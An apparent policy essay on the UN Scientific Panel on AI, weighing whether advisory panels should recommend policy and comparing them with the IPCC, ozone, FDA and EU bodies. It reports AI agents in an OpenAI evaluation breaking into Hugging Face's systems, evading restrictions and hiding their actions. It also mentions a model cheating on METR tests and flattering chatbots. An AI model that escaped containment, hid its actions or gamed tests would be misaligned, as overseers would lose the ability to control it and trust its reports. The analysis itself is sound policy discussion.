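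### The vote on the members

The Assembly had created the Panel without a vote, but the United States requested a vote on the list of members and lost 117 to 2. Only Paraguay voted with it. Russia, China and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to its Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, over what it called his close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. China asked the Panel to make help for developing countries a core issue, and Britain asked it to publish its working procedures, according to the United Nations.

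The Panel can't dictate anything, and two of its members are American academics, but the American delegate still said that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate" (Newsday, 2026). The rule against prescribing policy was supposed to reassure governments, but it didn't reassure the one with the most frontier companies. It may have helped with the other 117, because a panel that could recommend banning some models would probably have found it harder to get votes from Russia, China and the European Union at once.

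### Reasons to hold back

Suppose the Panel recommended that no company publish the weights of a model as capable as Larch. Hospitals everywhere might be safer, but a country with few data centres might lose its best chance of running such a model under its own control. Panel members know more than a minister about how Larch works, but they have no special knowledge of how much danger Zambians should accept in return for faster growth, and no mandate to decide that for them.

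Recommendations also give governments a reason to attack the science. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, a UN University brief (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025), cites an international assessment of agriculture that involved more than 400 experts between 2005 and 2008. The assessment's reports criticised industrial farming and advocated agroecology, which applies ecological principles to agriculture. The United States, Canada and Australia, all major food exporters, rejected the final assessment. If accepting a finding means accepting an unwelcome policy, a government may dispute the finding instead.

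Velasco and colleagues contrast this with the UN's committee on atomic radiation, which has assessed the effects of radiation since 1955 and leaves safety standards to bodies such as the IAEA. They think this separation has helped the committee keep its scientific authority. Velasco works for the UN office that coordinates the Panel's secretariat, so she isn't a neutral judge of its design. The agricultural case is also ambiguous, because food exporters might have rejected criticism of industrial farming even without any recommendations. Critics have also called the IPCC alarmist and too political despite its neutrality.

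A stronger argument is that governments can agree on facts even when they disagree about policy. American and Chinese officials disagree about who should govern AI, but both could accept a report that a certain model took over a practice network in 6 of 10 attempts. The Americans might respond by strengthening their own defences and the Chinese by proposing a treaty. If the report also endorsed the treaty, the Americans would have a reason to ignore it. Countries without their own testers would gain the most, because they could get the facts without joining either side.

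A panel that campaigns may also lose its readers' trust. If it had called for a pause in 2026, readers of its 2027 report would wonder whether it had picked the evidence to support the pause. Oweke argues that a panel needs both scientific credibility and political legitimacy, and that too much distance from governments can make its findings irrelevant to them. While co-chairing the Panel, Bengio signed the October letter calling for an international body to set containment standards. The rule covers the Panel's reports and not its members' private opinions, so he was free to sign, but a government that dislikes the next report could use his signature to dismiss it.

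In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke describes four roles for experts. Asked about Larch, a "pure scientist" would publish research and leave officials to find it. A "science arbiter" would answer officials' factual questions. An "issue advocate" would argue for a particular decision, such as banning the model. An "honest broker" would explain the range of possible decisions to officials.

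Pielke thinks all four roles have a place in a democracy. He objects mainly to "stealth" advocates, who push for a policy while claiming only to report the science. The book supports a ban on recommendations less strongly than it might seem to, because by Pielke's standard an open recommendation is better than a report that seems neutral but steers readers towards one policy.

### Rudner: how sure is sure enough?

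These arguments work only if experts can describe a danger without judging what matters. *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) argued that they can't. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's physicists had been that the first atomic explosion wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that was sure enough.

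Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*. Suppose testers give Larch 10 attempts at a practice network. A harmless model would get in by luck on 5% of attempts, and a dangerous one would succeed on 30%. The testers have to decide how many successes it takes before they call Larch dangerous:

| Successes needed to call Larch dangerous | Chance of a false alarm if it is harmless | Chance of missing the danger if it is dangerous |
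|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 40% | 3% |
| At least 2 | 9% | 15% |
| At least 3 | 1% | 38% |

Scientists often try to keep the chance of a false alarm below 5%. Testers who followed that custom would require three successes and would miss more than a third of dangerous models. That miss rate may be acceptable for belt buckles, but it is hard to defend when the danger is attacks on hospitals. More attempts would reduce both kinds of error, but testers would still have to choose how to balance them.

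If Rudner is right, a panel that either writes or declines to write "this model is dangerous" has judged whether the evidence is strong enough, given the harm a mistake would do.

### Jeffrey: give the probability

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is and let others decide what to do, rather than accept or reject hypotheses themselves. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. The same evidence could be good enough for a vet to give the vaccine to pet monkeys but not for a doctor to give it to children, so a scientist who simply declared it safe or unsafe would mislead one of them.

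A panel that followed Jeffrey's advice would write that Larch has a 5% chance of doing serious damage after release, never that "this model is dangerous", and would leave each government to apply its own threshold. This approach fits the rule against prescribing policy very well.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, and must have decided that the evidence for that hypothesis was good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he counted Rudner's point among the weightiest objections to his view. He also admitted that his view needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence supports a hypothesis, and that it doesn't match how scientists usually write. A physics textbook, for example, gives the laws of electromagnetism without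 attaching probabilities to them.

The lack of a reliable estimate is a bigger problem for AI than for vaccines, because a vaccine factory can at least test many samples from a batch. A panel could publish a range, such as 1% to 20%, but governments with different thresholds could still disagree about Larch. Choosing the range would also involve judgement.

### Douglas and Betz

Heather Douglas extends the argument to earlier stages of research in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* and in her 2009 book *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal*. Scientists also have to choose methods and classify ambiguous observations. In one of her examples, a study of the chemical dioxin, experts who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which showed cancer. Testers face a similar choice when a model cheats on a task, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests. Any probability based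 on the scores depends on how the testers count the cheated attempts.

Douglas still holds that values can help scientists decide how much evidence to require but can't replace evidence. By her standard, a panel could call Larch dangerous on weaker evidence because a missed danger would be terrible, but not because its members dislike the company or want stricter laws. The panel should also say openly which mistakes it was trying hardest to avoid.

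Gregor Betz's *In defence of the value free ideal* (2013) argues that scientists can avoid these value judgements by stating their uncertainty carefully. They can give a range, say only that something is possible, or make their assumptions part of the claim. With enough qualifications, a claim becomes so certain that nobody needs to weigh the consequences if it is wrong. Betz gives the IPCC as an example of this method.

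Betz's approach might replace "this model is dangerous" with "With its filters removed, this checkpoint took over an undefended practice network in 6 of 10 attempts." That sentence is almost beyond dispute, but a minister can't tell from it whether Larch could get into a real hospital's network, and someone has to make that inference. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, a reply to Betz, argues that the IPCC also has to "translate" its claims. For example, the IPCC uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66%, and evidence can't settle whether 66% is the right place to draw that line.

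A cautious panel can also leave out risks that people need to know about. Mahony describes complaints that the IPCC's 2007 report left out extreme projections of sea-level rise because they were very uncertain, although people who manage coastlines would want to know about them. Later researchers found that the IPCC tended to "err on the side of least drama". An AI panel that reported only what was nearly certain would say a lot about minor errors and very little about a model escaping human control.

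Most specialists now reject the ideal of value-free science, though the philosopher Matthew Brown notes that the question isn't completely settled. Even so, a panel need not recommend policies. It can admit that values affect how much evidence it requires and still leave the decision about Larch to governments. Rudner himself thought scientists could be more objective by stating their value judgements precisely. For the Panel, that would mean defining "dangerous" before it looked at a particular model and publishing the chances of a false alarm and a missed danger.

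### Maps of the options

In 2015, Ottmar Edenhofer, a former co-chair of the IPCC's working group on cutting emissions, and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch proposed a different role for panels. As Mahony describes it, experts would act as map-makers, showing policymakers several routes to a goal, with the likely consequences and side benefits of each, and taking account of people with different values. Policymakers would then choose a route, and might change the goal after seeing the consequences of pursuing it.

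For Larch, such a map might cover a full release, sales only to vetted customers, a three-month delay and publication of the weights. For each option, the panel would estimate how many attacks it might enable, what customers would gain or lose, and which countries would be worse off. The panel could then replace "this model is dangerous" with more useful statements, such as "publishing the weights would make this danger permanent". This is very close to Pielke's honest broker, and it doesn't obviously break the UN Scientific Panel's rule, because a panel may describe what a ban would do without recommending one.

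But a panel that maps policy options also chooses which ones to include. Beck and Oomen, two of the critics Mahony discusses, say the IPCC became a "corridor-maker" because its scenarios narrowed the options governments considered. Many scenarios relied on growing plants for fuel, burning them and storing the carbon dioxide underground. Nobody had shown that this would work on the necessary scale, but it made ambitious temperature targets look achievable, and some governments later included it in their plans.

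An AI panel could make a similar mistake if every option on its map assumed that companies would soon have reliable methods for controlling their models. Governments might then plan around methods that don't exist. The panel could guard against this by including at least one option in which the methods fail, and by asking both supporters and opponents of a pause which options are missing.

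## The case against panels that can only advise

If the UN Scientific Panel learned from published research that Larch could take over a hospital's network, it could write a brief about the danger, but nobody would have to reply. The case against panels that can only advise rests on five claims: they report more slowly than companies release models, they depend on what companies publish, nobody has to respond to their findings, their consensus wording hides disagreement, and governments can use them as a substitute for action.

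The Panel's first two publications, a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and a brief on AI agents on 21 September, are a small sample but enough to test most of this argument.

### Sixty-seven days

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) described an "evidence dilemma" in its preliminary report. Governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but the evidence lags behind the technology and may arrive too late for them to act.

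Some of the report's evidence was a little old when it came out. Its chart of AI test scores stops in the spring, before Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the best score in the chart rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. On Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The Panel also cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months.

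When it launched the report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) promised a first comprehensive assessment in 2027, and governments will next meet at the Global Dialogue in May of that year. If the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete keeps doubling at the same pace, it will by then be about 2.7 to 5.7 times what it was in July 2026.

Thematic briefs are supposed to fill the gaps between annual reports. The first covered the agents that got into Hugging Face's systems during an OpenAI evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*.

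| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 0 |
| 21 July | OpenAI confirms that its agents were responsible | 5 |
| 26 August | METR publishes its investigation | 41 |
| 1 September | Anthropic launches Mythos 5.1 | 47 |
| 21 September | The Panel publishes its brief | 67 |

By September, members of Congress had already responded with questions, two more laboratories had disclosed incidents of their own, and Bernie Sanders had written a bill to ban superintelligence, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*.

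Still, 67 days is quick for 40 experts who have to agree on a text. Under international aviation rules, investigators should produce a preliminary report on a crash within 30 days and a final one within a year if possible. Few people think these reports are useless just because they come after the crash. Their lessons can make later flights safer. A brief can likewise offer lessons for the next containment failure, but it can't help a government decide about Larch in a 30-day testing window. The Panel's speed is therefore a good reason not to give it release decisions, but a weaker reason to dismiss its reports.

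### What companies choose to share

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The Panel also depends on what companies disclose. Its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, draws on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR's investigation and wider research. The agents had been getting around restrictions since May, but outsiders had nothing to study until July. If Hugging Face had kept quiet, the Panel might not have been able to write about them.

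Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that the Panel criticises companies for assessing themselves and then relies on benchmark scores and forecasts from the same companies or people close to them. The objection is partly fair. The Panel's chart uses figures compiled by Epoch AI, which doesn't build frontier models, but it plots the best published score on each test without showing who ran the test. The Panel could easily fix this by marking which results come from a developer and which outsiders have reproduced.

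Tucker and colleagues have a similar complaint about money. The Panel named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose wealth comes from the technology industry), but gave no amounts or conditions and published no declarations of individual members' interests. Tucker and colleagues stress that this is not evidence of capture. They want itemised declarations, a standing committee on conflicts of interest, pooled funding, and a firewall between the scientists and the UN office that houses the Panel's secretariat, because that office has its own policy aims. They also disclosed their own connections. Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has also received Omidyar money.

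They also wondered whether governments could filter the Panel's conclusions, as they can with the climate panel's summaries. The UN neither reviews nor approves the findings, according to the press release for the September brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The questions about money remain unanswered.

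Better disclosure wouldn't give the Panel better data, however. One promising way to catch a deceptive model is to train a second program to recognise dishonesty from the model's internal activity. Outsiders can check that method on a closed model only if the company gives them access to its internals. A panel without access can at least list the evidence it requested and did not get, which would help governments judge the companies.

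### Nobody has to answer

The preliminary report went to the first Global Dialogue within a week of publication, and delegates could discuss the findings there and go home.

The September brief was better timed. The Panel published it during the General Assembly's busiest week, two days before the Security Council met to discuss frontier AI. The Center on International Cooperation describes that meeting as a ministerial briefing, a format in which ministers make statements. Neither the United States nor China had to explain what it would do about runaway AI agents.

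The leaders' call for mandatory testing came out on the same day as the brief, so it is very unlikely to have been a response to the brief. The Chinese and American governments announced their channel for AI incidents that week, but there is no sign that the Panel persuaded them to do so. In November António Guterres asked for a risk framework within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight", as quoted in The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that he also wanted countries to use comparable assessments and share lessons from serious incidents. He may well have had the brief in mind, but his request was not binding.

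The clearest sign of the Panel's influence is in another field, climate information. In November an initiative led by the UN, UNESCO and Brazil published voluntary guidance on the subject, and its chairs cited the Panel's remark that AI produces fluent text more easily than factual text, according to allAfrica's *New Initiative Targets AI and Reliable Climate Change Information*. By early December 2026, no government or UN body appeared to have made a binding decision because of either publication.

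A government that disagrees with the Panel can simply say nothing, and it will still have that option however long we wait. The September brief may yet prove influential, since eleven weeks is a short time in which to judge it and officials rarely announce which document changed their minds. Some of them may be using it to draft rules now.

### Disagreement and framing

The Panel's members affirmed their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the preliminary report ("unilateral" presumably means "unanimous"). A reader can't tell who disagreed, or about what. Tucker and colleagues think the Panel should have set out the competing views and the reasons for them, since its mandate includes recording disagreements.

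The September brief is somewhat better. It acknowledges that some experts find human extinction plausible while others consider it very unlikely, and that nobody has a reliable estimate. But it still doesn't explain why they disagree, which a minister would need to know to take a side.

The wording of a shared text can also settle a disputed question. In 2019 the OECD defined AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives". The Panel's definition instead describes machines that "perceive, learn and act", and Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, points out that this leaves people out. He argues that chatbots flatter because companies trained them in a way that rewarded it and then released them. He contrasts the Panel's wording with that of the climate panel, which keeps reminding readers that human activity causes global warming.

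His contrast is fair to the Panel's definition, but it weakens the general claim about consensus. In 2021 the IPCC called human influence on the climate "unequivocal" in a summary that governments had approved line by line. Scientists can agree on a blunt sentence if the evidence supports it. Salvaggio also found a blunt sentence in the Panel's report that attributes a set of harms mainly to "design and deployment decisions".

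Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, make this argument more sharply about the September brief. They ask why the Panel began with a case about agents, and why it treated OpenAI's poor security mainly as a problem with the model's goals. Although the Panel explained that words such as "cheat" were shorthand for observable behaviour, it later wrote that agents "willingly" risked going unrewarded to benefit the group. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson would rather rely on liability, so that a company whose system breaks into someone's servers has to pay.

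The critics are right that the Panel broke its own rule about language, but they make the brief sound more one-sided than it was. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes a passage on failures in network isolation, monitoring, response, and the handling of passwords and other credentials, all of which were OpenAI's responsibility. The press release gives neglected cybersecurity as the default explanation. The Panel also discussed liability, noting that courts would struggle to establish causes and that some losses could exceed what one company can pay. Even if a court made OpenAI compensate Hugging Face, engineers would still need to find out why the agents hid what they were doing.

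The press release calls the agents' goals the "more insidious and grave concern", which is a judgement about which danger matters more. Readers would benefit from knowing how many of the Panel's 40 members share it. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, argues that even deciding what counts as an opportunity or a risk is political. He thinks the Panel worries about the power of a few companies but recommends spreading AI in a way that would make poorer countries more dependent on them. If he is right, the report contains policy despite the rule against prescribing it.

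Leaving disagreements out of the text has some merit. A government can't dismiss a joint statement by 40 experts from every continent as easily as it can dismiss one scientist, and published votes would let each government quote the dissenter it prefers. The Panel could still print the main minority views with their reasons. It doesn't need new powers to do this, and having them wouldn't ensure that it did, since a regulator that could block Larch might also hide its internal disagreements.

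### The convenience of another study

In the 1980s the Reagan administration resisted limits on the pollution that causes acid rain, arguing that scientists needed to do more research. A ten-year federal research programme was already under way. Congress did not pass limits until 1990, the year the programme was due to finish. Much of the research was good, but opponents of regulation could use it as a respectable reason to wait.

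Something similar could happen with AI. Le Poidevin reported for Reuters that, on the day the Panel published its preliminary report, the UN's digital technology agency and a group of political and technology leaders announced another body, the AI for Good Global Commission. Its chairs are Paul Kagame, Rwanda's president, and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, which sells AI products. A government that wants to appear active can now send delegates to the Dialogue, read the Panel's reports and welcome the Commission without changing any laws.

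This is the hardest of the five claims to prove, because nobody knows what governments would have done without the Panel. The American government opposed both the Panel and global regulation, so it hasn't used the Panel as an excuse for inaction. The leaders who called for mandatory testing didn't treat the Panel as sufficient. Guterres suggested the opposite of the claim at the launch when he said, "We can no longer say we did not know", as quoted in dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*. A published warning does make it harder for governments to plead ignorance later, but it would do more if they also had to give a date by which they would respond.

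### How ozone scientists got a response

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to protect the ozone layer, has such dates. Its members must review their limits on ozone-destroying chemicals at least every four years, using assessments by panels of scientists and technical experts. The panels describe the state of the ozone layer and the available substitutes but don't set the limits.

The parties can then tighten the limits through an "adjustment". If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, as long as it includes most of the developing countries and most of the others. If all 198 parties voted, that would take at least 132 votes. The adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it. It normally takes effect six months after the UN notifies the parties.

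The original treaty required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the late 1990s. After new assessments, the parties agreed in 1990 to end production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. The shortcut works only for chemicals already on the list. To add new ones, the parties have to amend the treaty, and each country then decides whether to ratify the amendment.

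A treaty on frontier AI could borrow this procedure. Members might agree, for example, that a company must notify them about any model that takes over a standard practice network in at least half its attempts. If experts later found that models succeeding only a fifth of the time were already helping criminals, members could lower the threshold without renegotiating the treaty. But if the new danger was help with culturing a pathogen, which the treaty didn't cover, they would have to renegotiate it. Even lowering the threshold would take longer than the three months between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1.

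The ozone panels also get better data. Parties must report every year how much of each chemical they produce, import and export, so the experts don't depend on what manufacturers choose to publish.

Ozone was an easier problem in several ways. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. Substitutes were in development, and DuPont could expect to sell them. Countries that stayed out of the treaty could no longer trade the chemicals with members, and from the early 1990s a fund paid developing countries to switch.

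Frontier AI also has few producers. The Panel reports that institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025 and those in China 35, compared with 13 in the rest of the world, so two countries account for 88%. The bigger difference is in the substitutes available. A refrigerator can keep milk cold with another gas, but customers may want Larch precisely because it finds flaws in software, and the company would then lose the sale if it offered a model that couldn't.

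Governments signed the ozone treaty before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the hole over Antarctica. They accepted modest limits on incomplete evidence and promised to review them later. That is a sensible answer to the Panel's evidence dilemma, though it requires somebody to agree to the first limits.

### Drug votes and European alerts

The FDA often asks a committee of outside experts to discuss the evidence on a difficult question in public and vote, for example on whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The agency doesn't have to follow the vote. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, compared votes from 2008 to 2015 with the agency's later actions. The agency departed from the committee's advice in 22% of cases, and in three-quarters of those it was stricter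 than the committee.

Out of 100 votes, the agency would agree with the committee on about 78, be stricter on 16 or 17 and be more lenient on five or six. The numbers don't show who was right or that the votes caused the agreement, because the agency and the committee look at the same data and would often reach the same conclusion separately.

An advisory panel's vote is useful even when the agency ignores it. In November 2020, 10 of the 11 members of an FDA advisory committee voted against relying on the main favourable trial of the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm, and the other was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug seven months later, and three committee members resigned. Because the vote was public, anyone could see that the agency had overruled its advisers and ask why.

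The committee has power mostly because the agency must approve or reject the company's application after the committee votes. The Panel could vote that Larch is too dangerous, but there is no application for anyone to approve or reject.

The European Union's AI Act has a scientific panel, separate from the UN's. Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at European level. The alert must give the panel's facts and reasons. The European Commission may then use its powers under the Act to investigate, after informing the board of member state representatives.

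An alert about Larch could therefore lead the Commission to order restrictions on it. The experts could also ask the Commission to request information they need from the company, which the UN Panel can't do. Under the Article, the Commission "may" act on an alert but doesn't have to, though if it declined, 27 governments would know that its own experts had raised the alarm. The enforcement powers began only in August 2026, so it is too early to know how often it would decline.

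### What the climate panel changed

The IPCC has far less formal leverage than the ozone panels and a much longer record than either AI panel. Its first report came out in 1990, and governments signed a climate treaty two years later. Velasco and colleagues credit its assessments with providing the scientific basis for the Paris Agreement of 2015. Countries that joined that agreement must submit new climate plans every five years, after a collective review that draws on the IPCC, but each country decides how ambitious its plan will be.

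An international panel's advice can lead to national law even when some governments reject it. In a 2018 report, the IPCC found that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require global carbon dioxide emissions to reach net zero around 2050. At a UN conference that December, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused even to "welcome" the report. Britain asked its own Climate Change Committee what to do. The committee recommended a target of net zero by 2050, and Parliament made it law in June 2019, eight months after the IPCC published its report.

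The British committee has no power over emissions, but it can recommend policy, and the law requires the government to answer its yearly progress reports in Parliament. If ministers set a carbon limit different from the one it advises, they must explain why. The IPCC supplied the finding, and national law required ministers to respond to it.

Fossil-fuel emissions are nonetheless more than 60% higher than in 1990. It would be unfair to blame the IPCC for all of that, because fossil fuels power most of the world economy and nobody had a cheap substitute in 1990. Expected warming has fallen since the Paris Agreement, probably as much because of cheap solar panels as because of any scientific report. But anyone who cites the IPCC as proof that advice is enough has to explain why emissions rose for three decades.

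### Two complaints that sound alike

Critics of advisory panels often confuse the objection that experts are not allowed to recommend a policy with the objection that nobody has to act on their findings. The comparisons help to separate the two.

| Body | Do its experts recommend decisions? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Panel | No | Governments hear the findings; no duty to respond |
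| IPCC | No | Findings inform climate talks; each country sets its own plan |
| Ozone panels | They mainly assess the science and the options | Parties must review the limits and can make binding changes |
| US drug committees | Yes, by voting | The FDA must decide on the application, but can disagree |
| EU scientific panel | An alert need only describe a risk | The Commission may investigate |
| UK Climate Change Committee | Yes | The government must reply in Parliament |

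The second complaint is much better supported. The ozone panels didn't choose the limits, but they had a large effect because governments had promised to review those limits. The drug committees make recommendations, but their votes carry weight because a decision is due afterward.

Recommendations alone would also add little to the UN Panel's work. If the September brief had called for compulsory containment standards, it would have joined many similar requests. More than 20 political leaders asked for compulsory testing the same day, and no company or government had to answer them either.

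A duty to respond would add more, even if the Panel never recommended anything. Suppose the Panel could issue an alert like the European one, and the developer's home government then had 30 days to publish a reply. The alert might state only that agents had escaped from a test environment and that the same weakness could exist elsewhere. The American government could reply that it had investigated and found no danger, or that it disagreed, and either reply would give Australia something to check.

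Recommendations do have some value. A clear vote makes it easier to notice when a government has overruled its experts, and the British committee's targets give ministers something definite to accept or reject. But in both cases the law had already named the person who had to decide. For frontier models, governments would first have to agree internationally on who must decide, which is much harder than changing the Panel's mandate.

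### The defenders' replies

Defenders of advisory panels think governments must agree on facts before they can agree on rules. Velasco and colleagues use genetically modified crops as an example. After decades of studies, scientists largely agreed that approved crops were no riskier to health than ordinary ones, and much of the argument moved on to ethics, economics and governance. Countries still disagree, but they waste less time on a question that evidence can answer. An agreed account of why OpenAI's agents escaped could help the debate over containment rules in the same way.

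Their other main example, the UN committee on atomic radiation, fits the critics' case at least as well. Velasco and colleagues say that the committee relies on other bodies to act on its findings. Separating science from regulation is sound when a regulator can act on the findings, as is the case for radiation. The UN Scientific Panel, however, hands its findings to a conference.

Early reports can also change what governments talk about. The Panel may have influenced what speakers said about AI at the General Assembly in September, though the companies' products and the summer's break-ins would have prompted most of the speeches anyway. A foreign minister from a country with no AI institute could read a free account of the Hugging Face incident that didn't come from OpenAI, and ask better questions at the next meeting.

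The strongest reply is that if the Panel gained a right to be answered, it might lose the independence that makes its findings worth having. The United States voted against the Panel's members even though the Panel can only advise. If its findings triggered inquiries, governments that host AI companies might fight over every appointment, press for control of the text or cut its funding.

The Montreal Protocol on ozone shows that binding decisions need not drive countries away. The US Senate approved it by 83 votes to none, and every UN member has since joined. But the treaty rewarded countries that joined and restricted trade with those that didn't, and the largest producer of ozone-depleting chemicals wanted it. A world body for AI does not yet have any of these advantages.

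Governments could avoid some of the risk by leaving the Panel as it is and taking on the duty to respond themselves. The signatories of the September call could each promise to publish a response within 60 days of any Panel brief, stating what they will do and why. They could start with the brief on AI agents, which has been unanswered since 21 September. They would not need Washington's permission, and the scientists would still not be prescribing policy. The promise would not directly bind Larch's developer in California, but a signatory that found the danger serious would have to tell its voters whether it still meant to let the company sell Larch in their country.
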